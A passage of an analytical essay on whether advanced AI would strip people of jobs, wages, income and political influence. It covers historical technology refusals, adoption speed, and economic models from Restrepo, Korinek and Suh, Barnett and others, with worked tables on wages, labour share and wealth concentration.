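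**Textile and threshing machines.** The Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms and other machines in 1811 and 1812, failed to stop the machines from spreading. Mill owners wanted them because they lowered costs. The workers had no vote and no legal trade unions, so they relied on sabotage and threats. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the main revolt was over in less than two years. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s may have done better. According to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, threshing machines did not return on the same scale.

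The Luddite case is the most worrying of these because the owners' incentive to adopt machines was close to the one companies have for adopting AI. People harmed by the technology tried to stop it, and a state allied with the owners defeated them. Today's workers can vote and strike legally, and the screenwriters won their limits on AI without destroying machines. If people lost that political influence along with their jobs, they would be in a position more like the Luddites'.

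### How fast adoption can go

People may not need to stop a technology if it spreads slowly enough for them to adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They consider AI important but call it "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can stay in control of without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

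The essay distinguishes four stages, which *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on it, sets out. Invention produces new methods, such as ways of training models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and firms decide to use the products. During diffusion, organisations, laws and habits slowly adjust, which lets people get the full benefit.

Suppose the stages take 3, 2, 5 and 15 years, or 25 years in total. If AI made invention, the three-year stage, ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 22.3 years. This assumes that the later stages don't speed up too, but they might. A company that starts out with AI agents and a handful of staff has no old habits to change, and it could put slower rivals out of business before they adapt.

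Hospitals are an example of slower change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon outperform them. Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Air traffic control has changed even more slowly and still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the cost of the delay is well known.

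*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that people who claim AI is being adopted very rapidly confuse access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. Doctors were using AI widely, but often to transcribe notes. The share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

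ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought its growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. Barriers to adoption can also fall quickly. The guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically, so customers did not have to learn anything or reorganise their work. A talk to historians in November 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), still described the adoption of generative AI as normal, even boring. Chatbots can be widely used while hospitals and courts change slowly, and the number of users is a poor measure of how many decisions they have delegated.

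Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their forecast. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again predicted that change would take decades and said that people have a lot of "collective agency" in shaping it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 10 November 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. The
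statement describes AI as transformative and expects its abilities to keep improving quickly, but maintains that the speed of human and organisational change will matter more.

The statement also places more emphasis on self-improving AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it, though they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began improving itself. STABL plans to measure progress towards it. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

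Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they do not defend refusal. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as one example. In medicine, they would ask how to speed up drug trials so that patients benefit sooner from drugs that AI helps to discover.

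Slow institutions give people time to adapt, so reforms that remove delays also reduce that time. Faster drug trials may well be worth that loss, but faster adoption of AI judges by courts may not be. Slow adoption is not necessarily safe either, since gradual disempowerment could take decades. Extra years would help only if people used them to keep or strengthen their influence over institutions.

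### Two school districts say no

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students ("AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?", Education Week, September 2026). These large public bodies are refusing a cheap and popular product that many of their students already know how to use.

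The bans may also ease a small race among pupils. A pupil who writes an essay unaided can get a lower mark than a classmate who hands in a chatbot's work, so each has a reason to use AI even if both would learn more without it. Like the fine on every insurer in the earlier example, a district-wide ban removes that reason, provided that teachers can enforce it. Teachers can watch pupils in class but have little control over what they do at home.

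Schools are also unusually free to refuse AI. Most don't compete on price, and a district won't go bankrupt because a neighbouring one allows chatbots. Adults readily accept rules for children that they would resent for themselves. The bans leave everyone else in both cities free to use AI, and have little effect on whether companies build more capable models. They are only a few months old, so it is too early to know how long such a refusal can last.

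A school district could also try to redirect AI instead of banning it, perhaps by allowing only AI tutors that won't write students' essays. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk on AI in education, presents the case for refusal and challenges the word "normal". People who regard AI as normal may see less reason to ask whether a school needs it.

### Larger rewards and less obvious harms

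Advocates of full automation can reply that the technologies societies have given up mostly offered little or did obvious harm, and the cases above largely support this. Maas concedes in his Verfassungsblog essay that AI lacks much of what made restraint easier. States more readily abandoned technologies that took a long time to develop, had no profitable uses during development, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. Many companies are developing AI, and they can sell each new model while they work on the next.

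Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that countries can refuse a technology despite large rewards. They offered a state more military power than anything else, yet most governments that considered building them stopped. Some had an ally's protection or faced pressure from a great power, and a uranium plant is much harder to hide than a computer program. The example shows that countries can hold back when outsiders are able to detect cheating and offer something in return, but it gives little reason to expect them to refuse AI without such an arrangement.

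A large reward doesn't guarantee quick adoption either. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace takes this as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think. She also warns against assuming that every pressure is unlimited and that a rule is worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. But hardly anyone was working on penicillin, while some of the richest companies in the world are competing to build AI. The comparison is more useful as evidence that adoption isn't inevitable than as a forecast for the 2030s.

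The reply is also less convincing when it treats AI as a single technology. A country that gave up AI altogether would lose a great deal, but it might lose almost nothing by keeping chatbots out of primary schools or requiring a human judge to decide prison sentences. Societies routinely limit particular uses of other general technologies. They use electricity everywhere, for example, but restrict who may wire a hospital. Such limits put a country at a disadvantage mainly where rivals gain by ignoring them, as armies might.

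How clear the harm is can also change. Chernobyl turned many Italians against reactors that were already running, and a serious accident could likewise turn people against AI systems already in use. Grace points out that makers have no reason to build a machine they know will probably destroy them, so better evidence of that danger could weaken their incentive to build it, even without a treaty. Clearer evidence of harm helps much less with gradual disempowerment, because the company or ministry that adopts AI usually benefits. There may be no visible accident, and the people who lose influence may have welcomed most of the decisions that caused the loss.

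## Whether human work would lose its value

A country that requires human judges or teachers keeps some jobs for people, but people's pay in general depends on what their work adds once machines can do it too. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models this in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He concludes that people could keep earning decent wages in an economy that would produce almost as much without their work.

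### People and compute

Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the world's stock of compute will keep growing without limit. Compute here can include the energy and machinery that physical work requires.

In the model, people and compute can both do any task, and their contributions add up. If it takes 5 units of compute to match one translator, then 10 translators and 100 units of compute translate as much as 30 translators.

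Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that if the amount of it stays the same, the economy can grow indefinitely only if the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, science, logistics and national security as examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

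AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose every house needs one design and one roof, AI produces the designs, and people can build 100 roofs a year. Once AI has produced 100 designs for the year, using more compute for design adds nothing, while one more roof adds a whole house. Owners of compute therefore move some of it to roofing. They may never use it to replace handmade pottery if people are content with the same number of pots as they grow richer in other ways.

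In the simplest case AI does some of every kind of work, and in the long run output is

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s)).

- Y is total output.
- Q is the total amount of compute.
- H(s) is the number of people with skill s.
- CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to match one such person at the most compute-hungry task they can do.
- Σ means that the products are added up over all skills.
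- A is the output that one more unit of compute produces.

The formula follows from how much compute a worker saves. If a surgeon's work would otherwise take 50 units of compute, employing the surgeon frees those units for something else, so the surgeon is worth as much as 50 extra units. The bracket is the sum of the actual compute and the compute equivalent of everyone's work. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output, so output is a fixed multiple of the bracket. People add the most by doing whatever saves the most compute, which is why CEU refers to their most demanding task.

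The important change is the plus sign, which means that more compute adds to output without making anyone's work worth more. In an economy where production requires both people and machines, better machines make each worker more valuable.

In a competitive market, workers earn what one more of them would add to output. One more person with skill s adds CEU(s) to the bracket, so the wage is

W(s) = A × CEU(s).

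No employer will pay more, because the same money would buy enough compute to do the job. Dividing all wages by total output gives the labour share, and A cancels out:

labour share = Σ CEU(s) × H(s) / (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s)).

With a fixed population the top of the fraction stays the same while Q grows, so the labour share tends to zero.

The cost of the compute needed to replace a worker also caps pay in supplementary work that hasn't been automated. A potter might keep a job paying $30,000 a year because the compute to replace the potter would cost $50,000. If demand for pots pushed the potter's pay above $50,000, it would become worthwhile to automate pottery. People could therefore keep such jobs, but their pay wouldn't keep up with the economy.

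### One per cent of a very large income

Very rough estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, all eight billion people, counted as workers, supply 8 × 10^25 operations per second. The table shows what happens as AI compute grows, assuming that this work earns each person $20,000 a year, or $160 trillion in total.

| AI compute (operations per second) | Total output | Wage per person | Labour share | Output lost if half of workers stop |
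|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | $176 trillion | $20,000 | 91% | 45% |
| 8 × 10^25 | $320 trillion | $20,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 × 10^26 | $1,760 trillion | $20,000 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 8 × 10^27 | $16,160 trillion | $20,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

In the last row people are economically irrelevant, since output would fall by only 0.5% if half of them stopped working. A wage still buys as much as it did in the first row, because A × CEU hasn't fallen, so they are not poor. Average income, including income from compute, is about $2 million, but how much an ordinary person receives depends on who owns the compute. Restrepo's title refers to the last column. In the AGI economy, he writes, "we would not be missed" if half of us stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

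If a brain is equivalent to 10^18 operations, the labour share in the last row is 50%, and bringing it down to 1% takes a hundred times as much compute. The estimate affects only how soon the share falls that far. Better algorithms would make it fall sooner. If every task came to need a tenth of the compute, A would rise tenfold and every CEU would fall to a tenth, so wages would stay the same while the labour share fell as if compute had grown tenfold. Workers' wages fall when the compute needed for their own tasks drops faster than the compute needed for other tasks.

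The cap can also rise if AI does scientific research. In an extended version of the model, the resulting technology multiplies the output of both people and compute. If compute grows by 20% a year and new ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in Restrepo's notation), technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. The formula for output then implies that production workers' wages rise by 10% a year, even as their share of income goes to zero.

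Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they would be worth more there than in the rest of the economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already uses its resources to produce as much as possible, so their total wages outside the zone must be at least as high as the value of what they could produce inside it.

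The guarantee doesn't cover individual workers, whose wages depend heavily on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can spare the compute, and wages adjust gradually. If firms have enough compute but lack the algorithms, wages can drop suddenly after a breakthrough. Until then, people whose work AI can't yet do may earn a large premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares this to the American building trades, where some electricians were making $260,000 a year. In the model, the premium disappears once AI can do the last of their tasks. The article's title overstates Restrepo's view, which is only that much of today's work may never be automated.

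### Wages that rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a gloomier result by following wages through the transition. Its model divides work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and they do those tasks as well as people. Production requires all the tasks, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

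Automation raises wages by making the tasks left to humans more valuable, since plentiful machines do more of the other work. But it also crowds all the workers into those tasks, which pushes their pay down.

One of the paper's examples has ten times as much capital (meaning all kinds of machines) as labour. If the wage is 1 before any automation, the formulas give the following path:

| Tasks that machines can do | Wage | Output |
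|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| 91% and above | 1 | 11 |

In a model with ten units of capital and one unit of labour, wages rise almost sevenfold as machines take over tasks, then fall by about 85% as machines take over another nine percentage points of tasks. Wages finish falling while people still do the 9% of tasks that no machine can do. At that point, the capital is spread over ten-elevenths of the tasks and the labour over the remaining eleventh, so every task gets the same amount. Labour is no longer scarcer than capital, so a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

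Building more machines makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If there is an endless supply of ever harder tasks, then under the paper's numbers wages can grow forever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% a year. Faster automation therefore helps workers up to a point, after which they would benefit from slowing it down, although society would give up some output.

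Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output grow by about 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth future, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages crash but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A sudden fall in pay would therefore be weak evidence that human work had permanently lost its value.

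The two papers' predictions for full automation are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Once machines can do everything, Korinek and Suh's output is A × (capital + labour), which has the same form as Restrepo's formula. Wages in the table fall back to their level before any automation, but not below it. Restrepo's guarantee also compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation. The collapse is a fall from a peak that wages reached because machines were already doing much of the work.

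Workers today are somewhere on that path, and Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with 61% of tasks automated. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same criticism in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo. They accept that full automation may be better for workers than none, but doubt that it would be better than the partial automation they have now. They also cite research showing that wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. This greatly weakens Restrepo's reassurance, because the alternative to AGI is an economy that is already partly automated.

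Other assumptions account for the rest of the difference. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every task at a finite cost, whereas Korinek and Suh also consider tasks that machines never reach, which is why wages can rise forever in their model. In their model, technology can also advance faster than the supply of machines. The same is true of Restrepo's version with sudden breakthroughs, while in his gentler version firms wait for compute. People and machines eventually become equally good at every task in Korinek and Suh's model, but Restrepo's workers can still specialise in the tasks that are most expensive for machines to do, so their wages may end up higher than before automation.

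### What comparative advantage guarantees

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should specialise in goods where it has a comparative advantage, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make them than its partner would. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this to AI. Because people are limited by time and AI by compute, there could be work for both. Even if AI were better than any person at bookkeeping, its chips might be more valuable for other tasks, leaving the bookkeeping to people.

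Suppose an AI system can write either 100 reports or 50 letters in a day, and a person can write either one report or two letters. The AI gives up two reports for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only half a report, so the person should write letters. But if a day of the AI's time costs $100, a letter from it costs $2, so the person can charge no more than $2 a letter, or $4 for a full day's work. If the AI's price falls to $10 a day and nothing else changes, the person earns only 40 cents a day, despite still having a job and a comparative advantage in writing letters.

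In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion repost of an essay from two years earlier, the economist Noah Smith argues that well-paid human work could survive any improvement in AI. He has often had to correct readers who think he promised more than that. He accepts that people could be in trouble if they had to outbid AI for energy and farmland.

Restrepo's result seems to contradict Ricardo's theory of trade, because AI takes on all the bottleneck work instead of leaving some of it to people. Restrepo replies that the theory doesn't require both partners to specialise completely. When a very large country trades with a very small one, as AI would with people, the large country may produce both goods, and its costs then determine their prices. If only people did some essential task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and growth would stall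 until AI did it too.

Restrepo's argument is stronger. Comparative advantage is a reason to expect that people would have useful work, but their pay depends on the price of compute. Wages could be good if compute remains scarce and valuable.

### Land, energy and the subsistence wage

Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee for workers depends on the assumption that only compute and human skill are scarce. If production also requires scarce land, energy or minerals, people in a zone without AGI would have to compete for them with the AGI economy, and they might not be able to afford what they used to.

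Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, develops this possibility. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b.

L is labour, including AI that can replace workers, and K is other capital, such as factories and railways. A is now the level of technology, and a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. The wage equals the output added by one more worker, a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is less than 1, more labour lowers wages unless capital or technology also grows.

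Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, leaving 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the labour force by 100 before anyone can build more factories, wages fall by 84%. If the number of factories also grows by a factor of 100, wages still fall by 37% because the amount of land is fixed. Even if labour and capital both grew a thousandfold, doubling technology would keep wages where they were.

Barnett expects technology to improve that much for a while and thinks wages may well rise for many years after AGI. But he argues that it can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation eventually slows, and because land and energy remain scarce, each new AI worker then pushes wages lower.

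In the past, when wages fell too low to live on, people died or had fewer children, and the shortage of workers brought pay back up. If AI can do all the work, wages could fall as low as the cost of running AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. For example, a field might grow food for five people or hold solar panels that power machines doing the work of 500. Five people paid at the same rate for their work would earn a hundredth of what the machines earn for their owners, so they couldn't outbid those owners for the field.

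Adding capital, including machines, has raised wages for two centuries, but whether AI does the same depends more on whether it still needs human workers than on whether it counts as capital. Korinek and Suh treat AI as capital, and wages in their model still collapse once machines can do enough of the tasks. They also find that wages fare worse when materials are scarce. When materials account for 10% of output, wages in their slow scenario peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

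Wages in that version settle at a fixed level, which needn't be below subsistence. For them to fall below it, Barnett needs AI to keep multiplying until it has nearly exhausted both innovation and the available land. This is a good argument about the very long run, but his guess of a one-in-three chance by 2045 has to rest on the other possibility, that AI multiplies much faster than people can build the factories and railways it needs, though AI might help build those too.

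Restrepo thinks that AI would also expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages and land would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. But higher income from land would do little for people who rent. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply even as wages collapse, because people would have other sources of income.

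### Services that people want from people

All these arguments assume that customers will accept a machine's work if it is good or cheap enough. Thompson and colleagues doubt this for sport, where spectators pay to see human effort and achievement. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still follow human championships. *What Remains Scarce After AGI* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses one thing that might remain scarce, a broader "relational sector" in which customers value the person who provides the service as well as the result.

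Restrepo replies that enough compute could overcome most people's preference for a human. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked the human touch. These examples are convincing for services people buy mainly for their results, but much less so for a wedding, a football match or a visit from a friend.

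Wages would not be capped if people kept wanting some services only from other people and spent a steady share of their income on them, even a small one. In the last row of the earlier table, total output is $16,160 trillion. If people spent 5% of it on human services, eight billion workers would earn about $101,000 each, five times the wage that compute alone would support. The labour share would also stop falling at roughly 5%.

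The share must not fall as incomes grow, however, and there is evidence on both sides. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, which Restrepo's model leaves out. But customers buy many of these services for their results, which AI may provide more cheaply. Entertainers can also reach millions of people at once, so a society might spend heavily on human performers and still employ few of them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares this to what happened to horses after the car arrived, when people kept some for leisure but far fewer than before. No economic law ensures enough such jobs for everyone who wants one.

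Governments could reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for positions, such as priest and judge, that society chooses to keep for humans. They find that with enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing instead of collapsing. Thompson and colleagues add that some people want work for its own sake, and that full automation would frustrate that wish unless AI offered something as satisfying.

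Even so, the economy might be able to grow without these jobs. Thompson and colleagues show that Restrepo's main results may still hold under a weaker definition of AGI, in which AI can do enough kinds of work to keep output rising, but not all of them. Athletes could then keep their profession even though economic growth no longer depended on human work.

### How soon

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved earlier during 2026, but they often concern different events. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because, in mathematics, AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous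 open problems within about two years. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI does well, because both reward persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. AI that could do such research would speed up its own improvement.

Ege Erdil, another founder of Mechanize and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer. His median date for it is 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts that chance above 50%. They disagree mostly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that it could.

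Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the dispute and lists other reasons for doubt. Each advance in AI has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On the other side, METR has guessed that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. That supports Patel's view that the feedback has begun, but not that it will continue for as long as he expects.

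Patel's and Erdil's dates are closer than they look. An AI can match the best experts years before firms have automated every job, because firms also need enough chips and robots, and these must cost less than human workers. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would still leave most physical work to people. Patel (2026) rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Zvi similarly warns in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, his survey of recent forecasts, that people who compare timelines are often talking about different milestones.

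Restrepo's model gives a rough idea of how long the gap might be. He uses a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations per second. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform 80,000 times as many. If the world's compute doubled every year from 2023, it would match the brains around 2039, and if it doubled every two years, in the mid-2050s. The labour share would fall to half only at that point. Better algorithms could make this happen much sooner, because AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

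Thompson and colleagues warn that growth in compute could slow. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computer vision for many tasks for decades, even if computer vision's cost halves every year. That estimate is less relevant to a general-purpose model, whose developer can spread its cost over thousands of different jobs.

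## Whether people would keep income and power without work

Low wages don't have to make people poor. If AI did nearly all the work, everyone might live as pensioners do now, provided they owned enough assets, received enough in transfers, or had enough political power to insist on it.

### Living on capital

In the most hopeful scenario, people need to own only a small piece of the economy before it starts growing rapidly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* gives the example of someone with $25,000 in shares, who would have $2.5 million if the economy grew a hundredfold and share values kept pace. Philip Trammell similarly argued on Patel's podcast in June 2026 that if machines could do most of the work, capital would earn so much that even modest savings would provide a substantial income.

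But the investor has to keep the money invested. An economy that grows by 30% a year takes about 18 years to grow a hundredfold, and someone who lost their job in the first year would have spent $25,000 long before then. Many people also have nothing to invest. According to Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares held by American households, and the bottom 50% own 1%. Housing makes up about half of the bottom 50%'s assets, and an ordinary house can't be used to run AI or build robots.

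Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that capital would keep people in charge even if they started with all of it and nobody broke the law. He cites the landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats should have done well, but within a century or two they were at best a minor force.

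Landed aristocrats fell behind manufacturers partly because their wealth was in land. Land was a safe investment, but factories earned far more, and a manufacturer could start with one and keep reinvesting the profits. Aristocrats couldn't have bought a share in every new business, just as ordinary savers today can't buy into every start-up. Landlords also didn't know how much a factory site was worth to a manufacturer, so they charged too little rent and the manufacturer kept the difference. Beren expects AI systems that trade independently to profit from human owners' ignorance in the same way. Shareholders seldom know enough to overrule a company's managers, and they would have even less control over AI-run companies.

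### A richer household with a smaller share

Losses to newcomers also compound. Suppose total wealth is $100 trillion and a household owns $100,000, or one billionth of it. Suppose also that each time total wealth doubles, newcomers take half of the new wealth and existing owners share the other half in proportion to their holdings. If the household spends nothing, its wealth grows by 50% with each doubling.

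| Doublings | Total wealth | Household's wealth | Household's share (billionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 trillion | $100,000 | 1 |
| 1 | $200 trillion | $150,000 | 0.75 |
| 5 | $3,200 trillion | $759,000 | 0.24 |
| 10 | $102,400 trillion | $5.8 million | 0.06 |

After ten doublings, the household is 58 times as rich, but its share of total wealth has fallen by 94%. It can buy much more of anything that machines make. But if land prices rose as fast as total wealth, its money would buy only about an eighteenth as much land as before.

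The result depends heavily on how much the newcomers take. Beren argues that if even 1% of value goes to them in each round of growth, the original owners' share must eventually shrink to almost nothing. But if newcomers took 1% of the new wealth in this example instead of half, the household's share would fall by only 5% over ten doublings. It would take 138 doublings to halve, by which time total wealth would be more than 10^41 times as large. Beren also guesses that established owners receive less than half of the value created in today's economy, which is more worrying. He still thinks people could live far better than they do now while their share of the economy dwindled, so the essay predicts relative disempowerment more than poverty.

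### Inequality among owners

Trammell and Patel worry more about existing fortunes than about newcomers. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. But if robots can swing the hammers, accumulating capital no longer helps workers much, and Piketty's theory starts to hold.

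Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. If nearly all income came from capital, the income figure would rise towards those for wealth and shares, perhaps to 0.95. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

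It could then keep rising. If a rich family's wealth grew by 10% a year and a poorer family's by 8%, the ratio between them would grow to two and a half times its starting value in fifty years. Trammell and Patel think such differences are likely because large investors can buy into promising companies before the public can. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell has since sounded less worried about access, telling Patel's listeners that it is already fairly easy to invest in most of the economy and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public before long.

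If everyone did earn the same return, inequality would stop growing but wouldn't shrink. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes this possibility, in which AI gives everybody equally good investment advice and nobody can get ahead by working or starting a business. A family with a thousandth of its neighbour's wealth would still have a thousandth a century later, although both might be very rich.

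In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. He points out that capital must keep earning enough to justify further investment, even as it accumulates. Rapid progress makes this harder, because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, the next machine must earn more than 33% a year. If it earns less, people stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

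This is a good objection to the prediction that a few families will own almost everything. It is less reassuring about inequality, because even a capital share of 80% would be extreme. At that share, if people owned all capital as unequally as they own public shares, the richest 1% would get about 43% of national income from capital alone.

### Living on transfers

People who own nothing could still live on payments from the state, and growth would make these easier to afford. World output is about $110 trillion a year. If it grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would give eight billion people nearly $14,000 each, about today's average income. Astral Codex Ten notes that Americans already redistribute about 25% of income through government and another 2% through charity. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution could become more acceptable, because governments would no longer need to let people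 keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages.

The payments might have to start before the economy grows. Suppose a company replaces 100 programmers who each earn $100,000 a year with AI that costs $95,000 a year for each programmer replaced. The programmers lose $10 million a year and the company saves $500,000, so even a tax that took all of the savings would replace only 5% of their pay. Patel discussed this kind of "messy middle" with Trammell and Alex Imas. Trammell thinks it would probably be brief, because AI that could replace so many people would also make the economy grow quickly.

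Imas worries about a slow loss of good jobs, which might never force governments to act. American telephone operators lost their jobs to automatic exchanges between about 1920 and 1940, and mostly found worse-paid work. By contrast, a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency, and governments spent heavily when the COVID-19 pandemic caused unemployment to jump.

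Poorer countries are in a weaker position. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing equipment that made their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that source of growth to disappear if robots do the work. Payments from richer governments would probably not replace it. In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that even the United States would extend a basic income to foreigners.

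Rich countries would also have to find something to tax. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, but investors can move new investment elsewhere. If capital earns 5% a year, investors who respond to a tax rise by reinvesting their returns in a rival country need about a decade to build up twice as much capital there. If capital earns 100%, they need less than a year. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI where people use it, partly because such a tax is harder to avoid by moving.

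Albrecht thinks a capital tax would hurt workers even if every country adopted it. Savers would invest less until pre-tax returns rose enough to give them the after-tax return they wanted. Workers would then have fewer machines, so they would produce and earn less. This matters a great deal while most people live on wages. Once wages are a tiny part of income, the main drawback is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel think is worth accepting to limit inequality.

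The Intelligence Curse makes a gloomier argument from history, citing *The Great Leveler*, a book that says large reductions in inequality almost always came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics rather than deliberate political choice. But keeping people out of poverty is much easier than making them equal. Many democracies built pension and health systems while large fortunes survived, and after enough growth, a decent income for everyone would take only a small share of output.

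Whether people got that share would depend on politics. Imas told Patel that a government cheque would leave people "at the mercy of the elected official for basic needs", and like Davidson he thinks owning shares would be safer. But Kulveit's reply to Davidson, that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, applies here too.

### Votes in a state that doesn't need workers

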